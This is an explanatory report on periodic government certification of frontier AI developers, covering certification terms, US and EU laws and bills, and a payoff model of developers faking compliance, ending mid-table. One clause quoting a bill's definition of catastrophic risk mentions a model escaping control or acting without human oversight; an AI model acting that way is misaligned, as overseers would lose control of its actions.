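# Periodic Government Certification of AI Developers and How It Can Be Gamed

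## What it means to certify an AI developer

In periodic certification of an AI developer, a government agency or a government-licensed outside body reviews the developer at set intervals and formally states whether its safety practices meet a published standard. Most of the interest concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Certification is much older than AI. Independent bodies certify household appliances under the American ENERGY STAR programme, and companies worldwide hold certificates for quality management. A few laws and bills now extend the idea to AI developers.

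A developer that wants a certificate may find easier ways to get one than becoming safer. Gaming means doing anything that raises the chance of being certified without a matching rise in safety. Its two main forms are staging the evidence that reviewers see and lobbying over the rules they apply.

### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows much about its own safety that nobody else can check. Its staff know how long they tested a model before release, which warnings managers overruled, and how well the company guards the model's files. A customer sees only the product and what the developer chooses to publish. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry, and *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) treats narrowing it as a primary role of certification. The gap makes it harder for outsiders to choose a supplier and to check that the supplier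 is keeping its word.

One user will rarely notice bias in a system's outputs, but someone who collects many observations can. Cihon and colleagues call hidden qualities like this, which eventually come to light, credence attributes. Potemkin attributes concern what went on inside the company, so outsiders cannot identify them without inside information. Examples are a developer's security and how thoroughly it tested its model. Nobody can tell from using a model whether its maker tested it for three days or three months. Much of what an official would want to know about a frontier developer is of this kind. An assessor (the person or body that carries out the review) can look at the records, talk to the staff, and then vouch for the findings to people who have no such access.

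The asymmetry may also discourage safety spending. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the Digital Trust Council issued in July 2026 to argue for independent certification, applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI. Buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from one that merely advertises care will discount both claims equally. The careful developer then cannot charge more for its safety teams and testing, which weakens the business case for them. The paper's evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. So investors doubt their own judgement, but the survey doesn't show that careful developers earn less.

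Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue against simply having developers publish more, because a developer that documents its weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. Readers also cannot verify the disclosures. An assessor bound to confidentiality could examine the same weaknesses without publishing them, which is probably the best argument for certification over transparency alone.

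The lemons argument is about buyers, but the worst risks from frontier AI also fall on other people. People harmed by a cyberattack that a model helped carry out may never have dealt with the model's developer, and better-informed customers would not necessarily protect them. Governments therefore have a reason to take part in certification, since they can attach legal consequences to the result.

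### Certification, audit, accreditation and licence

People use "audit", "certification" and "declaration" loosely, but the differences affect what a developer has shown. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies publish for this field, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and objectively evaluating how far it meets specified requirements. An audit can produce only a report. Certification adds a decision that the requirements are met and a formal statement to that effect from a third party. If the developer issues the statement about itself, it is a declaration. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

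ISO/IEC require a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no user interest in the thing assessed, and they list regulators acting for consumers among those who do have a user interest. On a strict reading, a safety agency that reviewed a developer itself would not be certifying it. But the term is ordinarily used more broadly. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes certification programmes that federal, state and local governments run for everything from meat to amusement rides. The broader sense suits AI, where the certifier might be an agency, a company or a nonprofit. In this sense, certification is a formal statement by a body other than the developer that the developer, its model or its management system meets a stated standard.

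Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough to assess others. The accreditation body examines the assessor, which then examines the developer, and a mistake at either level can lead to a bad certificate.

A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. A developer refused a licence must therefore stop, while one that fails a voluntary certification can continue without the certificate's benefits. The law can combine the two by making a certificate a condition of getting a licence. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of radio transmitters, which in the United States must have a certificate from a private body approved by the federal communications regulator.

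Certification also depends on earlier work by others. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, place it last of five layers, after laws, standards, assessment procedures, and the tools and metrics for carrying them out. They observe that a law may require a fairness assessment of an AI system without specifying a method, so different assessors evaluate systems inconsistently. Under a law that required "adequate" safety testing, two honest assessors could likewise disagree about the same developer without either breaking a rule.

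### Company, model or management system

A certificate may cover a single model. As in product certification, the assessor tests a particular version against stated requirements, and the result holds for that version. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why a model makes an awkward target. Developers combine several models with other software, and the capabilities and risks of the resulting system increasingly depend on that software and on the computing power used to run it. A model could therefore become more dangerous within months even if nobody altered it. The paper is about which businesses a statute should cover, and it proposes targeting large developers, identified for instance by their annual spending on AI research. Its reasoning applies fairly directly to certificates.

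A certificate may instead cover a management system, which is how an organization assigns responsibility, identifies risks and responds to faults. The international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC (2025) set additional rules for the bodies that certify organizations against it. A certified organization has shown that it has suitable procedures and follows them, but not that any particular model is safe.

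A company certificate, as proposed for frontier developers, would cover the management system, the tests of particular models, and conduct that no model test would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of how a company handles secret algorithms and how it watches for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues were fairly optimistic about certifying organizations. They judged that such certificates could be accurate because auditors already have robust methods for examining organizations, but noted that organizations could use their familiarity with those methods to game the system. Neither of the two programmes for organizations in their sample was running at the time.

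A certificate that covers a whole company can remain valid after the evidence for it is out of date. If an assessor examines a developer in March, most of the concrete evidence will concern the model the developer had then. If the developer releases a new model in September, with abilities that nobody tested in the spring, the certificate still stands because it covers the company. This is defensible if the procedures that worked for the first model also work for the second. Cihon and colleagues recommend relying on criteria of enduring value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. But precautions that were adequate for a model unable to help with a cyberattack may be inadequate for one that can, and someone who reads the certificate cannot tell whether the developer's precautions are still adequate.

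### One cycle, from application to withdrawal

Northfell is an invented developer whose current model is called N1. The steps below follow ISO/IEC's rules for certifying management systems, with the additions for AI, as given in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation board uses for certifiers in this field. A government scheme for frontier developers could choose other intervals and stronger powers, but it would need most of these steps in some form.

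Before Northfell applies, somebody has written the standard, accredited the assessors and decided which developers the scheme covers. These decisions are subject to lobbying when they are first made and whenever the rules are revised.

Northfell applies in January. It states what it wants certified, describes its sites, staff and outsourced work, and names any consultant who helped build its management system. The assessor checks its own competence to do the job and accepts or declines. The scope the two sides agree on matters for years because the audit covers nothing outside it. The rules therefore require the assessor to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

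The assessment has two stages. Broadly, the assessor first studies how Northfell has set up its system and works out what evidence to look for, then checks whether practice matches the documents. Staging first becomes possible during this check, and it can recur at every later audit.

Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify Northfell. By then, Northfell must have corrected any major fault, and the assessor must have verified the correction. For a minor fault, an accepted plan to correct it is enough, so a developer may still have known minor faults when it receives its certificate. If the assessor cannot verify the major corrections within six months of the end of the second stage, it must repeat that stage before recommending certification.

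If Northfell passes in June, its certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal year and the first within twelve months of the decision. Surveillance audits take place on site but need not cover the whole system. Auditors review complaints, earlier faults and what has changed. Between audits, Northfell must report without delay anything that may affect its system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes, but not a new model. If Northfell releases N2 in October under unchanged procedures, it could argue that it had nothing to report until the next audit.

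The expiry date on a certificate can also mislead. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates within the three-year cycle, partly to ensure clients paid for the next audit and partly to stop them misusing a longer certificate. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice and requires the certificate to show when the three-year cycle ends. The certificate may mention that its validity depends on yearly surveillance, but it need not. An outsider could therefore see two years left on a certificate whose holder has just refused an audit.

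For renewal in the third year, the assessor examines the whole system again and considers how it performed over the cycle. If a major fault is still uncorrected when the certificate expires, the certificate lapses. Northfell then has six months to complete the outstanding work, after which it needs at least a new second-stage audit.

The assessor can withdraw the certificate, meaning suspend or cancel it, at any time before it expires. It must suspend the certificate if, for example, Northfell seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or does not allow audits when they are due. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If Northfell has not resolved the problem by the assessor's deadline, the assessor cancels the certificate or narrows its scope.

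### When a certificate tracks safety

A certificate is a reliable sign of safety when safe developers pass, unsafe developers fail, and the difference between them lasts until the next review. An assessor who passes every developer meets the first condition, but the public learns nothing about which developers are safe.

Certification can work only if the standard is right. Carnahan and Phelps imagine someone who wants assurance that a coffee pot is electrically safe and relies on a standard that covers the cord but leaves out the heating element. The pot could pass every test honestly and still be dangerous. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling, where the criteria do not achieve the scheme's purpose even when everyone meets them. The other failure they describe, symbol-substance decoupling, occurs when the certificate misdescribes its holder. A false pass, meaning a certificate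 given to a developer that does not meet the standard, is a failure of this second kind. Certifying an unsafe developer that meets a weak standard is not a false pass, although the certificate still fails to track safety.

How much damage false passes do depends on how common they are relative to true ones. Let *b* be the share of applicants that meet the standard, *p* the chance that such an applicant passes, and *f* the chance that an applicant below the standard passes. Then the share of certificates that are false passes is

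(1 − *b*)*f* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants meet the standard, and that the assessor passes 95% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40. That makes 57 true passes and 8 false ones, so about 12% of certified developers fall short of the standard, compared with 40% of applicants. The certificate is useful evidence that a developer meets the standard. Now suppose the assessor still passes 95% of the developers that meet the standard, but also passes 80% of those that don't. Then 32 of the 89 certificates, or 36%, are false passes, and someone who learns that a developer is certified has learned almost nothing about whether it meets the standard.

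These figures describe the day of the decision. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that even a flawless evaluation before release captures a single moment in a system's life. The same is true of a company review, because staff can leave and budgets can shrink afterwards. The better assessor issued 65 certificates, 57 of them to developers that met the standard. If 2% of the holders still meeting the standard slipped below it each month and none of the others improved, the share meeting it would fall from 88% to about 69% within a year, without any error by the assessor or gaming by anyone. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment over a single check, by independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than relying only on the applicant's documents.

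## Laws and proposals for reviewing AI developers

As of December 2026, no government appears to issue frontier developers a periodic safety certificate, meaning an official statement, renewed at intervals, that a company's safety practices meet a standard. California has passed a law on choosing assessors, Illinois will require annual audits, and members of the US Congress have proposed several stronger schemes. China requires chatbots to pass a test, but the test assesses the product rather than the developer's safety practices.

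The schemes also differ in what they test. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, in which they describe the severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. A reviewer can check whether a company follows its framework, or judge whether following it would keep the risk acceptably low. A company with a very weak framework could still pass the first kind of review.

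### Laws in California, Illinois and the EU

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as a voluntary framework, the first of its kind in the nation. The law takes effect on 1 January, but the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they are independent of the companies they assess, though an IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates if the payment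 doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

This is accreditation, as this report uses the term. The law provides for criteria that assessors must meet but leaves open what a developer would have to do to pass. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do are not required to do so again. The agency must publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but it does not have to report how any developer did.

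A developer would gain fairly little from an audit under this law. If somebody sues over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill was originally much closer to certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves summaries of the earlier versions, in which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. Certified developers would have had some protection in court, which legislators later removed. Some later drafts, but not the signed text, would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a separate measure on a registry of AI auditors, also became law.

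Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. This is probably the closest American law comes to requiring periodic review of frontier developers, although an audit does not have to end in a pass or a fail.

The European Union's AI Act provides for certificates that expire. For some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, an independent "notified body" must examine the system against the Act's requirements before issuing a certificate. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the maker needs a reassessment to extend it. The duties behind these certificates have not yet taken effect, and they don't cover general-purpose models themselves. If a company builds a frontier model into a high-risk product, the certificate covers the product, not how the model's developer tests its models or protects them from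 theft.

A frontier developer can already get a periodic certificate for its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but no government requires it to.

### Voluntary federal arrangements

Two federal arrangements also involve outside review, and companies comply with both voluntarily. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company could ignore its auditor without breaking any law, though it would be breaking a public promise.

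Under the testing programme in Executive Order 14409, the government itself reviews AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan described the order in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as calling on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. Because the review covers only models, it would not show how managers respond to bad test results. It may still give officials useful practice if they later have to run a compulsory scheme.

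### Compliance and adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, also introduced the most detailed proposal for compulsory review, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The July text applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it sorts them by size. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so regulation could release companies from the scheme but not bring in new ones.

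Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor would need demonstrated competence but no government licence. It would report whether the company had substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

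Suppose Northfell, the invented developer, promises in its framework to test every new model for two weeks for its ability to help with biological weapons. If the records show two weeks of testing, Northfell has complied. The auditor may think two weeks is far too short, but Northfell did not hire it to judge that. If Northfell had promised six weeks and tested for four, it would be in breach despite testing for twice as long.

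A compliance audit on its own therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. The bill offers some protection against this, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. How much the minimum requirements would help depends on how specific they are, since a rule that frameworks must "identify risk thresholds" would let each developer choose its own thresholds.

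Very large developers would face a further review that addresses this problem more directly. The bill would require each of them to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months and would also review models that the company uses only internally. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. If new information invalidated a favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days.

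If the IVO delivered its report on 1 March, the Under Secretary and Northfell would both receive it that day. Northfell would have until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it had done or intended to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have up to seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions were adequate. By 31 March, Northfell would have to send the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

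The opinion is a formal statement by an outside body, issued at least twice a year, about whether the developer meets a stated standard. A favourable opinion would therefore amount to certification in the sense used here, although the bill doesn't call it a certificate.

The difficulty lies in the standard the IVO must apply, which is whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

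The assessor has to consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and risks, and one simple way is to compare expected values. An assessor who expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will do $1 trillion in damage would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model. A colleague who puts the chance at 10% would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and fail it. Competent people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of an event that has never happened. Because the test compares benefits with risks, a developer could also pass it by making a model more useful without making it any less dangerous.

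The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including third-party audits, rely on methods and metrics that do not yet exist. FRONTIER requires each prospective IVO to propose its own methods. The Under Secretary must find them adequate before granting a licence and must revisit them if the technology makes them obsolete. This allows work to begin, but the Under Secretary has no established method to compare the proposals with. Two licensed IVOs might also use quite different tests.

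### What happens after a bad report

FRONTIER punishes a developer more severely for violating its own framework than for having an inadequate one. A large developer could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The adequacy review carries penalties of the same size, but they are for obstructing or ignoring the process: failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline, or misrepresenting the response. A very large developer that opened its records and answered on time would not obviously owe anything merely because the IVO found its precautions inadequate. Regulations might change that, since the Under Secretary has to write provisions on when corrective action is mandatory.

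The power to stop a model applies only at a much higher level of danger. An IVO that finds a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then through renewable orders of up to 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. In the wide range of situations between "inadequate" and "imminent", an IVO could keep sending critical reports while the developer kept its model on the market.

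The sponsors may be relying on publicity, since the developer must publish the IVO's report. But the developer can redact trade secrets and anything that bears on security or its own risk-prevention mechanisms, and the last category could cover much of the report's subject matter.

The bill has one licence-like requirement: a large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file, renewed each year, to lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. But the statement mostly covers the company's ownership and contact details, and nobody has to approve its safety practices before it files.

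The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing. However, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

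Under the bill, very large developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, this duty would not bind anyone until about the middle of 2028.

### The November revision and rival proposals

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and said in a press release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Either way, H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current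 Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that it also "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. It is too early to compare that check with FRONTIER's because the sponsors were still collecting advice on the legislative text.

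Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. Under the draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that, under the policy paper behind the draft, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly research spending exceeded $1 billion. FRONTIER's tiers, by contrast, require a company to exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold.

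CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. The process for stopping a model is one difference that supports his view. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce issues the order and the developer can challenge it afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for the order. Both would bar other parts of the executive branch from suspending a model on such grounds. That clause matters to Anthropic because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June.

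Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters, which are more like licences. Companies would have to get them reapproved every ten years, and executives would provide certifications every quarter. In this report's terms, the quarterly certifications would be declarations, since the company would be vouching for itself. Whoever approved a charter would know almost nothing about the models its holder would be building ten years later, so most of the scheme's value would depend on the quarterly certifications and on who checked them.

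Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a new standards body, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a new agency modelled on aviation regulation. An aviation regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, whereas under FRONTIER a developer could release a model first and wait for the IVO's next report.

The table compares the schemes whose main terms are reasonably clear.

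| Scheme and status | Who is covered | Who assesses | Standard and interval | Compulsory or not, and what follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (signed; rules for assessors due by January 2028) | AI companies that volunteer | State-designated private IVOs | The IVO's own methods; no interval | Voluntary; no automatic consequence, but an audit is relevant evidence in court |
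| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers | Outside auditors | Annual audit from 2028 | Compulsory |
| EU AI Act (law; high-risk duties not yet in effect) | Makers of some high-risk systems, not of general-purpose models as such | Notified bodies | The Act's requirements; certificates last up to four or five years | Compulsory for those systems; the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
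| ISO/IEC 42001 (in use) | Organizations that volunteer | Accredited certifiers | Management-system standard; three-year cycle with yearly surveillance | Voluntary; suspension or cancellation |
| White House Accord (signed) | Six companies | External auditor | Internal controls | Voluntary and unenforceable |
| Executive Order 14409 (signed) | Developers that volunteer a model | Federal government | 30-day review of a model | Voluntary |
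| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill, July text) | Large frontier developers | Independent third party | The developer's own framework; every year | Compulsory; penalties for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill, July text) | Very large frontier developers | Federally licensed IVO | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; at least every six months | Compulsory; no stated penalty for an adverse finding alone, but an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
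| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier developers | Outside reviewers | Federal safety requirements | Compulsory; civil penalties and emergency powers |
| Anthropic's draft (private draft) | The largest developers | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Periodic review of the company and its models | Compulsory; Commerce can ask a judge to halt a model that poses an imminent severe risk |

### Whether a federal law would replace the state ones

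FRONTIER's July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Its definition of auditing expressly includes any state requirement that a developer obtain certification. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's transparency law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the statutes the bill addresses. SB 813 might survive preemption because it puts no duty on developers.

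Illinois's annual audits are due to begin in 2028, so a federal act passed in 2027 could cancel them before the first one took place. FRONTIER would replace them with its own annual compliance audit and, for very large developers, the adequacy review as well. That may be a better scheme overall, but there could be a gap of a year or more while the Commerce Department wrote its rules and licensed the first IVOs.

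Trahan's November revision instead uses what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws with weaker protections and leave those with stronger ones in place. The SAFE AI outline also leaves states free to go further. Anthropic's draft, however, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

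Industry groups would prefer a single rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued at a December panel for a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the privacy advocate Alan Butler replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal minimum would cause disputes over which law is "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises but does not answer. For example, if a state required an annual audit by government inspectors and the federal act required a private audit every six months, it would be unclear which protects people better.

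Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January after winning November's election, so any federal law is somewhat more likely to leave room for state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

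### Licences, government review and private assessors

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, opposes licensing AI developers. The main worry about a licence is the power it gives the agency that issues it. An agency that can refuse permission can also delay it, and a developer waiting for an answer is in much the same position as one that has been refused. Officials could use that power for reasons unrelated to safety, and established companies can usually withstand the wait better than new ones.

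A scheme without a formal licence could have a similar effect if there were too few assessors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* imagines a city where only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The essay directs this criticism partly at FRONTIER, though it acknowledges that the bill applies the IVO requirement only to very large developers and orders a yearly study of the assessor market. Under the July text, however, a developer does not need an IVO's approval before it releases a model, and the duty to hire one starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO with capacity to take on work. A shortage would therefore be more likely to lead to penalties or rushed assessments than to keep a model off the market.

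According to Amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. FRONTIER gives his position some support, since an IVO that finds a developer's precautions inadequate can say so twice a year but has no power to make the company change them. A government reviewer with authority to block a release would not have this problem, but it would have the power that Ball and other opponents of licensing fear.

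There is also a practical argument for private assessors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by probing a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which have to negotiate for access. Compulsory assessments would bring them money, staff and a right of access, and so might speed up the science. This is a reasonable argument for paying more people to develop tests, but a weaker one for relying on their verdicts in the meantime, since private assessors would lack valid tests too.

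A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have begun with a testing programme. Its text, on Congress.wiki, provides for a plan that would then use the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Assessors would start with methods that had already been tried, but frontier developers would go without compulsory certification while the government learned how to do it.

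## What a certificate brings and what losing it costs

The benefits that come with a certificate affect how hard a developer will work to pass and how tempted it will be to cheat. Once it has passed, its conduct depends largely on whether regulators would take those benefits away, which they can be surprisingly reluctant to do.

### What a developer can gain

A certificate is most valuable where the law requires one before a product can be put on the market. The European Union's rule for some high-risk AI systems will work this way once it takes effect, but nobody seems to have adopted such a rule for frontier developers as such. Even the FRONTIER Act would generally let a developer keep selling after a bad report.

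A certificate could also give an AI agent access to other companies' platforms. These agents are programs that operate a user's own accounts to carry out tasks like comparing products or booking a trip. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that a platform should lose the right to refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent meets a published standard on matters such as user authorization, audit logs and data use. The platform could still refuse uncertified agents. The proposal would certify agents rather than companies.

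Governments can also reserve public contracts for certified suppliers, which requires no new power over private sales. None of the American schemes described so far appears to do this. But according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, FRONTIER would preserve state rules on what states themselves buy and use, so a state that could no longer order audits could probably still ask its suppliers for a certificate. Developers would take the threat of losing such contracts seriously. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute was about how the customer wanted to use the models, and a government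 that tied its contracts to a certificate would need published criteria to keep such disputes out of the decision.

California's SB 813 already gives developers weak protection in court by making an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. The clause, as reproduced on GovBuddy, does not mention the audit's result, so a developer might still cite a mediocre report, although the plaintiff could then quote its criticisms. Missing one of the law's standards also does not by itself make a developer liable. An earlier version offered stronger protection, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "powerful affirmative defense", but legislators dropped it.

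Exemption from routine inspections is an established reward in workplace safety. It would matter little to frontier developers at present, because no American agency routinely inspects them. SB 813 includes a much smaller benefit, requiring the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits and reports already prepared for similar requirements.

Insurers could also charge certified developers less. Companies in the federal workplace-safety scheme discussed below mention lower workers' compensation premiums as a benefit, but those premiums fall because the companies report fewer injuries. A safe company without a certificate would probably get lower premiums too. Frontier AI has no comparable record of claims, so an insurer would have to take the certificate largely on trust. None of the AI schemes covered so far includes an insurance discount.

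The government can offer companies prestige without legislation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that the government could encourage companies to join the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 by letting them say that their models had passed. Companies already use government testing in this way. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) told customers that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had no certificate to support this statement, but the statement probably brought it some of the benefits of one.

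A government can end market access or stop placing contracts on a particular day, but the benefits of prestige are harder to take away. Customers who signed up because of a certificate may stay after the developer loses it, and the developer keeps whatever it earned while certified.

### The choice between complying and faking

Suppose that a certificate brings a developer a benefit *B*. Meeting the standard costs *c*, and faking compliance costs *f*. A faker has a chance *p* of discovery, in which case it loses the certificate and pays a penalty *P*. (The letters *p* and *f* had other meanings in the formula for false passes.)

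A developer that complies ends up with *B* − *c*. One that fakes keeps the benefit with probability 1 − *p*, pays for the fake in any case, and pays the penalty with probability *p*. On average it gets

(1 − *p*)*B* − *f* − *pP*.

Complying is better when *B* − *c* is larger than this amount. Taking *B* from both sides and rearranging gives

*c* − *f* < *p*(*B* + *P*).

The left side is what the developer saves by faking. The right side is what it can expect to lose by it.

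Suppose a certificate is worth $100 million (*B*) to Northfell, the invented developer. Honest compliance costs $40 million (*c*), faking it costs $5 million (*f*), and the penalty if caught is $100 million (*P*). Honest compliance is then worth $60 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, faking is worth 90 − 5 − 10 = $75 million, so Northfell does better by cheating. At 20%, faking is worth only 80 − 5 − 20 = $55 million, so Northfell does better by complying. Faking and complying are worth the same when the chance of discovery is 35/200, or 17.5%.

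If the authorities fine a faker but never withdraw its certificate, Northfell keeps the full 100 whether or not it is caught. At a 20% chance of discovery, faking is then worth 100 − 5 − 20 = 75, which again makes it the better option.

| | Payoff at *p* = 0.1 | Payoff at *p* = 0.2 | Honesty pays once *p* exceeds |
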